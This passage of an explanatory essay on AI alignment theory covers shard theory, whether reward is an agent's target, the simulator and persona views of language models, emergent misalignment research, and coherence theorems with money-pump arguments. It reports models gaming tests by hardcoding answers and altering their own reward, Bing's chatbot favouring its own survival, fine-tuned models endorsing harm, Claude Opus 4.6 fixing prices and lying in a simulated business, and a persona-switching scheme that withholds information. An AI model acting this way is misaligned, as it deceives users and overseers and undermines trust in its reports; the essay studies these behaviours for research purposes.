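An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An older child can either drink juice or go and play with a friend. She knows the juice is in a cupboard, and the only thing that varies is whether the cupboard door is open. Her juice shard bids 3 when she can see the juice and 1 when she only remembers it, and her friend shard bids 2 in both cases.

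| Cupboard door | Bid for juice | Bid for friend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3 | 2 | Juice |
| Closed | 1 | 2 | Friend |

The door makes no real difference to what she can get or how easily. An expected-utility maximizer that preferred the juice would also choose it with the door closed. As with the walker who took her umbrella on Monday but not on Tuesday, a single utility function fits both choices only if it treats juice she sees and juice she remembers as different outcomes.

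Daniel Filan raised a similar case while interviewing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), and Pope explained it in terms of shards. People who are trying to eat well sometimes hide the Oreos. If someone had one fixed utility for eating an Oreo and another for being fit, she would weigh them up and get the same answer wherever the Oreo was, so hiding it would be pointless. It makes sense if the sight of an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise quiet. The shards that are active while she thinks about her health can then favor a plan that keeps the Oreo out of sight. (A maximizer might also hide the Oreo if looking at it was unpleasant, but this doesn't seem to be the usual reason.)

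Hiding an Oreo takes planning. The person has to predict how she will behave when she sees it, and act now to prevent that.

Pope and Turner don't specify how to calculate a bid from someone's history of rewards or how bids combine. In the juice example's table, the highest bid always wins. Neural networks often produce probabilities instead, and a common method makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. With that method, the child would choose the juice 73% of the time with the door open and 27% with it closed.

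The table also omits the plan of taking the juice to the friend's house. Both shards would bid for that plan, giving it 5 with the door open and 3 with it closed, so it would win either way if the child thought of it. Pope said that shards influence both whether an idea like this occurs to someone and whether they then choose it. He declined to say whether the same shard does both, because he didn't think there was any evidence about it. The bids would also change with experience, since whatever the child does may lead to more reinforcement.

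Pope answered the objection that a planner that picks the plan with the highest total bid is a maximizer, with the bids as its utility. He argued that a person's internal scores are reliable only for the sorts of things she has learned from, and compared them to a program trained on just 200 examples to judge whether text was positive. Searching all possible inputs for the highest score would probably turn up nonsense. People also don't try to maximize their internal scores. If they did, they would want brain surgery to convince them that everything was going well.

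This is convincing about people, who consider only a few plans before they act. Its implications are less clear for an AI that could search through millions of plans and might find some that scored well for bad reasons.

### Is reward what the agent is after?

Turner also argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not usually make reward its main goal. His argument was about how training changes a network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of the kind he had in mind, the training program changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, after each action by

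Δθ = α × *R* × ∇ log π(*a* given *s*)

Here π(*a* given *s*) is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. *R* is the reward that followed, and α is a small number that limits the size of each step. If *R* is positive, the action becomes more likely, and a bigger *R* means a bigger change. The training program uses *R* to calculate the change, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent *R*.

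In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in the can. The rewards strengthen the parts of the robot's network that recognize trash and pick it up. Turner doubted that the robot would try to press the button itself if it later learned what the button does, because its decisions would still come from shards concerned with trash. It could also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is. People can avoid cocaine for similar reasons, even if they know it would be very rewarding.

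Under certain conditions, some reinforcement-learning algorithms will provably eventually find the behavior with the highest reward. Turner argued that these conditions don't hold for real agents, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

A harder objection is that training selects for reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is always the only red object around, training will favor a robot that looks for red objects as much as one that looks for reward. Like MIRI, he pointed to evolution, which selected for reproduction but did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes.

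Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, thought this answer would get weaker as training became broader. Over thousands of different tasks, redness and trash stop being reliable signs of reward, and fewer things consistently accompany it. Agents that aim directly at reward might then do better than agents that don't. This is a serious worry about language models, which developers train on a great variety of tasks. Turner himself didn't rule out reward-seeking. In a discussion with Chan, he gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would care about reward at least somewhat.

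Turner's argument also applied most directly to algorithms like REINFORCE. He had looked less closely at systems like AlphaZero, which uses a learned evaluation to search for good moves while it plays.

Even if Turner is right, the robot may not have the values its designers intended. For example, it might have learned to get trash out of sight, and start stuffing it behind the sofa. Turner's argument is a reason to think the robot is less likely to seize the button, but not that its goals will be good.

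Turner revised part of this argument in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). By then language models were known for cheating on their tasks, such as by writing a program that contained the answers to its tests instead of solving the problem. Turner said this differed from seeking reward for its own sake, because the models had found an unintended way to pass and had not tampered with the reward. In an experiment that gradually nudged the language model Claude toward changing its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, by his count.

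But Turner gave up one of his reasons for doubting that agents would seek reward. In 2022 he had thought that an agent would develop its main values before it learned anything about reward, and so would have few thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes smart AI systems as always trying to get reward, and models might come to fit the stereotype. For these reasons, and because he thought it would be easy to deliberately make a model seek reward, Turner now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022.

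He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it unprompted. He said that to prove him wrong, a model would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time when it could not have both, on many kinds of task. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been told or specifically trained to do this.

One reader replied that models increasingly seemed to want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, and that this could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons. This is a good point, because a model that tampers with tests to pass them isn't doing what its users wanted, whether or not it cares about reward.

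### Which claims are essential?

Turner's revision was about reward, and it left the account of shards and bidding as it was. People can accept some parts of shard theory without the others, and in late 2022 Chan divided it into nine theses. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum post, repeats his list, which in plainer words is:

1. Agents are well described as being made of shards.
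2. Shards are generally about things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and not about sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent pursues.
5. Shards that act strategically will take control of the agent.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the course of its training, but not much on the design of its network.
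7. Designers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards.
8. Alignment researchers need not treat "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent learns the wrong lesson from its rewards, as a problem.
9. The theory is a good account of how people's values form.

Shard theory's core claim is that agents are made of context-activated influences. The next three theses explain where these influences come from and how they produce action. Someone could accept all of this and reject the rest, including the idea that strategic shards will later take over.

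Chan agreed that the course of training matters to some extent. For example, a simple learner that expects nothing good from any route and always takes the one it rates highest may stick forever with the first route that rewards it. But this dependence on training makes it harder to believe that designers can control an agent's values. Chan described small networks that learned a kind of arithmetic from identical data but came to rely on different internal patterns, depending only on their random starting numbers. Such accidents might also change what a more complicated network values. Turner had sketched a series of training stages meant to produce an AI that values diamonds, but nobody had shown that such a schedule would work.

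The thesis about goal misgeneralization depends on this kind of control. Shard theorists accept that an agent can learn to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. They think designers should choose rewards for the values they will produce, instead of trying to write a reward function that would be safe for an agent to maximize. This advice is sensible only if designers can predict which values a set of rewards will produce.

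The evidence about people is mixed. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* compares the theory with research on learning and finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which people and animals learn to associate a situation with a reward. But the paper also finds that the theory neglects top-down influences on what people value. For example, reading a book about farming might make someone lose her taste for a dozen foods at once.

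Another objection, from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, is that many human values are partly heritable. Turner responded to this kind of evidence by arguing that mathematical ability is heritable too, though genes presumably don't contain any mathematics. Genes might affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. So heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but the theory hasn't explained it in detail.

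### Is there enough here to be wrong?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated what many machine-learning researchers already assumed, that neural networks are just a set of heuristics. He was interested in how simple heuristics might combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts. In his view, Pope and Turner had ignored this question because they were so keen to reject the expected-utility maximizer.

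Turner replied that he had always taken "a set of heuristics" to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules. He himself was concerned with how intelligence is built, step by step, from interlocking shards. He agreed that the account had a substantial gap, and said he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material.

The baby example supports Turner's distinction between the two ideas. A baby following only a collection of shallow rules wouldn't turn around for juice it only believes is there. But Ngo was right about the gap, because Pope and Turner say that a planner develops and that shards bid for its plans without explaining how the planner works or how much each shard counts. Chan had complained that there was no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

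This makes the theory hard to test. On AXRP, Pope said that most of the theory's successes were retrodictions, meaning explanations of facts that people already knew. The theory does rule out some things, such as a widespread fear of tall sunflowers, because no built-in reward circuit has anything to do with them. Evidence that the brain doesn't learn by reinforcement, or that evolution built in most human values directly, would seriously undermine the theory as an account of people.

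Pope predicted that useful AI systems would not pursue roughly the same thing in every context. He described a language model whose developers had trained it too hard to write positive text. It turned every conversation into a discussion of a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding. Pope considered such a model useless, but Filan observed that bringing any subject around to weddings takes some flexibility. The example shows that training can produce something close to a single fixed aim. Pope's prediction therefore depends on such systems staying useless, and a highly capable and useful AI that pursued one aim everywhere would count strongly against it.

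A more direct test would change the context while keeping an agent's options and their results the same, as with the cupboard door. If the agent's choices stayed the same across a wide range of contexts, a single ranking of outcomes would predict them better than a collection of shards. For Pope, however, a context can include the agent's own thoughts, which complicates the test. When Filan said that he was a vegan and turned down meat on principle even with a menu in front of him, Pope suggested that people might have a learned preference for consistent beliefs. That may be true, but with enough such shards the theory could fit any behavior. The test is fair only if shard theorists say beforehand which contexts should make a difference. Turner later looked for such contexts in a small maze-running network that he and his colleagues studied.

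## If a language model imitates characters, where are its goals?

Shard theory describes a single agent whose motives depend on the context. In another account, the trained network behind a chatbot is a simulator, which can write in the voices of many different characters but is distinct from them and isn't an agent itself. An author writing as janus proposed this in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) built on the essay and compared a chatbot to an improvising actor. A character that the model enacts is called a persona, and it has its own apparent goals and manner.

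### Prediction without a goal

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model takes in existing text and gives a probability to every possible next word. The training program then computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next.

Suppose "tea" follows the words "a cup of" 70% of the time in the training text, and "coffee" the other 30%. A model that assigns them those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that assigns 99% to "tea" and 1% to "coffee" averages 1.39. A predictor therefore does best by matching the frequencies in the text, whereas an expected-utility maximizer always takes the option with the highest score.

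During pre-training, the next word always comes from the document, whatever the model guesses, so the model can't lower its penalty by steering the text toward something easier to predict. For this reason, janus argued, pre-training gives a model no incentive to make the world more predictable or to avoid being switched off. This argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't rule out a network picking up some goal by accident.

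To generate text, software picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this many times can produce a story whose characters want things. A thief in the story can plan a robbery and look for another way in if the door is locked, so the character is goal-directed. The same model would just as readily continue a story about the detective who catches her. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but don't contain the answers.

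### Which character is speaking?

Shanahan and his coauthors illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot that hasn't written down a choice has only the conversation to go on, so it gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and his coauthors think the chatbot's character is like the object, in that many characters are possible at the start and each line of the conversation makes some less likely.

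For an ideal predictor, this narrowing follows Bayes' rule. Imagine a transcript of a conversation with a machine, which could be either a polite helper or a resentful robot from science fiction. The predictor starts with 90% on the helper and 10% on the robot. Then the user writes that engineers are going to delete the machine tonight. Suppose this line has a probability of 0.1 in transcripts with the helper and 0.8 in transcripts with the robot. (Any particular sentence would be far less likely than that, but only the ratio matters.) The probability of the robot becomes

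(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

Suppose the helper would threaten the user 1% of the time and the robot 50% of the time. Before the line about deletion, the chance of a threat is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%. After it, the chance is about 24%. A second line that favors the robot just as strongly would raise the robot's probability to 88% and the chance of a threat to about 44%. The characters and the predictor's rule stay the same throughout.

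A shard theorist would also expect context to matter, but it can strengthen a single motive, as the sight of juice does in the child, and leave the rest of her unchanged. Evidence about which character is speaking should instead change many traits together, because a resentful robot differs from a polite helper in its manners and honesty as well as its goals.

No real network is an ideal predictor, and Shanahan and his coauthors leave open whether a model contains anything like a list of characters. Prediction can also require more than imitating whoever wrote the text. Yudkowsky's example is a web page that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes well. So "simulator" is a reasonable description of how the text unfolds, but it is little help in understanding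 the computation that produces each word.

The view offers an explanation for some alarming conversations. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The chatbot could have drawn this answer from its training text, which was full of people who want to live and fictional machines that fight back. It didn't need to calculate, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would, that staying on would serve some goal. Shanahan and his coauthors took little comfort from this, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can still cheat someone out of real money while playing a part.

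### One favored persona

An early way to make a chatbot was to put sample conversations in front of the user's message. One group used fourteen, all showing a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same style. Developers now also use post-training, adjusting the network so that its replies in such conversations come closer to what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training mostly refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, out of the many that the model learned from text. They say that it is sensible to ask what the Assistant believes and wants, as one would about a character in a novel, even if it is a mistake to ask this about the network.

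Reinforcement learning can act much like extra evidence about who is speaking. One common method rewards good replies but also penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Under ideal conditions, this multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose replies in the helper's voice get a reward of 1 and replies in the robot's voice get 0. If β is 1, the robot's share falls from 10% to about 4%. If β is 0.1, it falls to about one in 200,000. Even then, six lines like the one about deletion would bring the robot's share back above 50% if the model still weighed evidence as before.

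Some of Claude's behavior is hard to explain without referring to characters from its training text. Marks and his coauthors wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

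There is also evidence from inside the networks. Anthropic found patterns of internal activity, which it calls persona vectors, that control character traits. Marks and colleagues report that prompts and further training shift the same patterns, as one would expect if both changed which character the model enacts. They also describe work on a pattern that is strong when a model acts as an assistant. This pattern existed before post-training, when it was associated with helpful, professional human characters. When researchers pushed activity in the opposite direction, models seemed to forget that they were AI assistants.

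In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the assistant character was poorly defined. When developers first asked models to play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained little about what one was like. Later models could fill in the character from what people had written about earlier models, including predictions that AI systems would turn out to be dangerous.

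Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that such predictions had much effect, because he thought post-training was strong enough to override whatever the model had picked up from them. Another reader replied that many different characters could behave well throughout post-training, including some that were only pretending, and that the earlier text might affect which of these the model ended up with. Marks and his coauthors cite an experiment that supports nostalgebraist's side. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Post-training, at least at the strength used there, did not override all the effects of the earlier text.

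### What happened after training on insecure code

If a model treats its training examples as evidence about a character, a narrow lesson could have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, some of them about harming or enslaving people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

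When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model still learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare the two kinds of training to praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in a school play. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, but writing them on request for a class is just being helpful.

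In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause inside the network. They compared GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. Several features were associated with misaligned personas. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behavior, which they called the toxic persona feature, could also be used to predict whether a model would be misaligned. In the pre-training text, it was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior.

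Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found much the same in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. When they strengthened single features in well-behaved models, the models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

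The results fit badly with the rival explanation that fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a new overall goal of harming people, because the model answered most of the questions harmlessly. A model with such a goal might hide it, but it would have little reason to reveal it in one answer out of five. In another version of the experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and its answers to other questions were misaligned only when the trigger was there.

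A more serious rival explanation doesn't involve characters. Fine-tuning may just shift the network's internal activity in some direction, and the shift may carry over to other prompts because the network uses the same machinery for them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found results that fit this explanation. The shifts for training prompts and test questions overlapped to a moderate or high degree, and the network's activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less broad damage, but did not find a good one.

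But the persona view also predicts a shared shift. It adds a reason why the shift should involve villains and why a request for insecure code should prevent it. The evidence favors the persona view on both points. The same evidence is weaker support for a complete character with settled goals, since many characters share traits like sarcasm and deception. A feature that becomes active in some contexts and changes what the model does also looks rather like a shard. The main difference is that shards come from past reinforcement, while these features seem to come from learning to predict text.

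### Does heavy reinforcement end the simulation?

The main objection to the simulator view is that it describes models at the end of pre-training, and developers then train them further. Shanahan and his coauthors limited their account to models that had only been pre-trained, and said that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down after reinforcement learning.

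In reinforcement learning, a model may write many steps, such as the edits needed to fix a program, before it receives a score for the result. An early step can raise the score by changing what happens later. Training can therefore reward the network for steering events, which it couldn't do when every next word came from a document. AlphaZero learned Go through reinforcement learning with no human characters to imitate, so its ability to pursue a win can't have come from imitating one.

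Marks and his coauthors consider several views of where a post-trained model's goals might be. In one popular view, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The monster has its own aims and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program, and any goals are the Assistant's.

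They also describe a possibility between these, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing personas. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for keeping users talking, and the network learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. None of the personas would need to care how long the conversation lasts, but the system as a whole would still be goal-directed in a crude way, like the robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it bumps into a chair.

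Such a mechanism could even deceive people without any character telling a lie. For example, a model might be able to enact both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers trained it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to enact Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics came up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know. Someone who checked each character for dishonesty would find nothing wrong, even though the system would be withholding information it had.

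The usual reply to the objection is that training tends to reuse what a network already has. A model that has learned to write about thieves, detectives and doctors has already learned a flexible way to pursue goals, and post-training mostly teaches it to say things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might say. In support of this, one study that Marks and colleagues cite found that fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so at least some reinforcement learning leaves these character-like effects in place. However, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new abilities.

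One experiment shows that post-training can change more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and his coauthors gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was flipping a coin, cut off just before the result. Heads meant Claude would work out a probability with dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude filled in "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model consistently favored the outcome that led to Claude's preferred task, while the model before post-training usually gave each outcome a probability close to 50%.

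Predicting coin flips alone wouldn't explain this, and the Assistant wasn't speaking. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, or the Assistant's traits may be carrying over to other characters. Either way, the preference affects more than the persona's own words, so the strict version of the simulator view is wrong about this model.

It is harder to say how far the looser version will hold. Marks and his coauthors had not noticed the persona model becoming a worse guide to Claude during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they had not measured this. They thought the persona model might fail if post-training grew much further, or if developers trained models for work unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. A model's behavior can be hard to interpret even in familiar work.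 When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profits, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. It may have been enacting a ruthless businessman, or reinforcement learning may have taught it to do whatever raised the score, and its behavior in that one test would look much the same either way.

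## Do coherence theorems show that capable agents must maximize expected utility?

Shards and personas would both make a system's choices depend heavily on context. Premise 2 of the risk argument implies that a very capable system's choices would depend little on context, because a system without one consistent utility function would supposedly keep harming itself by its own standards. Some writers say mathematicians have proved this, citing results known as coherence theorems. In the most famous of these, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function.

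### The four axioms

Their theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one. The theorem uses four axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
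- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers some chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would rather gamble between A and C than take B when the chance of A is high enough, and would rather take B when that chance is low enough.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function. Most people break independence in the experiment with the $1 million and $5 million prizes, and language models also break the axioms widely, though less often when they reason for longer, according to research cited in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026).

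An agent that breaks an axiom doesn't fit the formula, but the theorem doesn't establish that this harms the agent. A defender of premise 2 still has to explain what the agent loses by breaking the axiom.

### Paying to go in circles

The usual explanation is a money pump, which is a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. For another $1 it swaps C for B, and for a third it swaps B for A. It now has what it started with, minus $3, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

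In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky tells this story with pizza toppings and a penny. He adds that the penny can stand for time or anything else the agent could have used to get something it wants.

Preferences that depend on context can have the same effect. The child in the juice example chose juice when the cupboard door was open and visiting her friend when it was closed. Suppose she would pay $1 to switch to whichever option she preferred at the moment. Someone could open the door and charge her $1 to swap the visit for the juice, then close the door and charge her another $1 to swap back. She would lose $2 each round.

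Yudkowsky also describes a pump for people who break independence in the experiment with the two prizes. A switch starts on "safe" and can be moved to "risky". Someone is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million on the safe setting, or a 90% chance of $5 million on the risky one. Before the flip, the safe setting therefore gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, and the risky one a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers the second, so she pays a penny to move the switch to "risky". The coin lands tails. Now she could have $1 million for certain, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her a penny after heads and two pennies after tails.

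Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy is better in some way she cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky thinks that many theorems connect dominated strategies with departures from expected utility. If an agent isn't visibly wasting things it wants, he argues, an observer can describe its choices as maximizing expected utility. People are unlikely to catch a machine much smarter than they are in such mistakes, because it could notice them too. So by default, a sufficiently advanced AI should look to people at least roughly like an expected-utility maximizer.

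This is more careful than saying that every advanced AI will be an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and he calls his examples intuitive arguments, not proofs. The inference could still fail if the description gives no information about what the machine will do, or if an agent can avoid dominated strategies without fitting the description.

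### The robot that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that describing an agent as maximizing expected utility is uninformative by itself, because any behavior fits some utility function.

A simple version of Shah's argument involves a robot that constantly twitches and never does anything else. Its utility function gives 1 to every history in which the robot has only ever twitched, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximizes this function because it always gets 1, the highest possible score. A similar function exists for any other policy, giving 1 to the histories in which the system follows that policy and 0 to the rest. This is possible because the function ranks whole histories, including the system's own actions, and not just the state the world ends up in.

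The twitching robot is safe from money pumps because it doesn't trade, but it isn't goal-directed and has no use for money or computers. Some utility function fits its behavior, just as one fits Stockfish's, so the existence of such a function doesn't show that a machine is goal-directed.

The trick can also defend an agent that seems to have fallen for a money pump. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but it may have valued bananas more than apples at the first trade, carrots more than bananas at the second, and apples more than carrots at the third. In that case, each trade got it what it wanted at the time and was worth the penny.

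Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, but said that this was a fact about the people who build AI systems, not a consequence of the systems' intelligence. He also expected that a system with a utility function written into it would usually be goal-directed, because any function someone could write down would have to be fairly simple.

A better reply is to specify beforehand what the agent cares about. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She wants more of each fruit and doesn't care about trading for its own sake. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples with no gain. We can't explain this by saying that she likes apples more on some days than others, because that would contradict what we said she wanted. On these assumptions, she has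 to trade at consistent rates to avoid wasting fruit. The same reasoning applies to money, energy and time if an agent values them only for what it can do with them.

Shah had conceded some of this. He said the theorem was more interesting when outcomes were states of the world at a particular time, but he saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be about such states. Descriptions of the world at a single time also leave out some things people care about. For example, whether someone has kept a promise depends on what she said earlier.

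The reply restores the content of the theorem, but only by adding an assumption about what the agent wants. Bales suggests some ways to support such an assumption, such as studying current training methods or arguing that simple utility functions are easier to compute with. An AI that gets 1 unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, anywhere and at any time, would have a reason to gather resources because its goal covers so much. No coherence theorem shows that an AI will have a goal like that.

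### Two ways of having no preference

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, objected to the other part of the inference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he reviewed the results that writers on AI had cited and found none showing that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
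| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fit a utility function | Any connection with losses |
| Savage's theorem | Much the same, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any connection with losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability can lead to a sure loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
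| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | An argument for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Yudkowsky's example is someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. She values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and loses a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason for her to change her probabilities, but it has nothing to do with whether she prefers apples to oranges.

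Thornley focused on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one of them distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot you add a dollar to. But suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has a preferential gap, so her preferences are incomplete and no utility function can represent them.

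Doubts about completeness are older than the debate about AI. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several decision theorists who didn't think rationality required it, including Leonard Savage, whose theorem is in the table. Defenders of completeness commonly argue that people do choose in the end. Thornley replies that they may be choosing arbitrarily, which doesn't show that they are indifferent.

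An agent with preference gaps can be money-pumped too. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A+. A trader offers B, and the agent may as well accept. Then the trader offers A for B, and again the agent may as well accept. It ends up with A when it could have kept A+, so it has lost a dollar.

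But the agent's preferences did not require it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss, under which an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it took B, and it likes A less than A+, so it refuses A and keeps the album.

The rule would be a poor defense if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent has given up A+ and must now choose between A and a third option, C. The rule forbids A, so the agent must take C, which would go against its preferences if it liked C less than A. But then it would also like C less than A+, so every option available after the first trade would be worse than A+. The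 agent would have foreseen this and kept A+.

John Wentworth, another writer on alignment, had suggested trading only for things the agent strictly prefers to what it has. This rule blocks the pump above, but it can also make the agent miss gains. Suppose the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets the extra dollar that comes with A+. To get it, the agent has to consider the whole series of trades at the start.

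### Should the past matter?

Under Thornley's rule, an agent choosing between B and A refuses A if it once held A+, but might accept A if it didn't. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects this dependence on the agent's past. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he argues for completeness on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. On this principle, taking A can't be irrational once A+ is gone. Since the two trades together are irrational, the first trade must be the mistake, and Gustafsson uses this to construct a money pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose.

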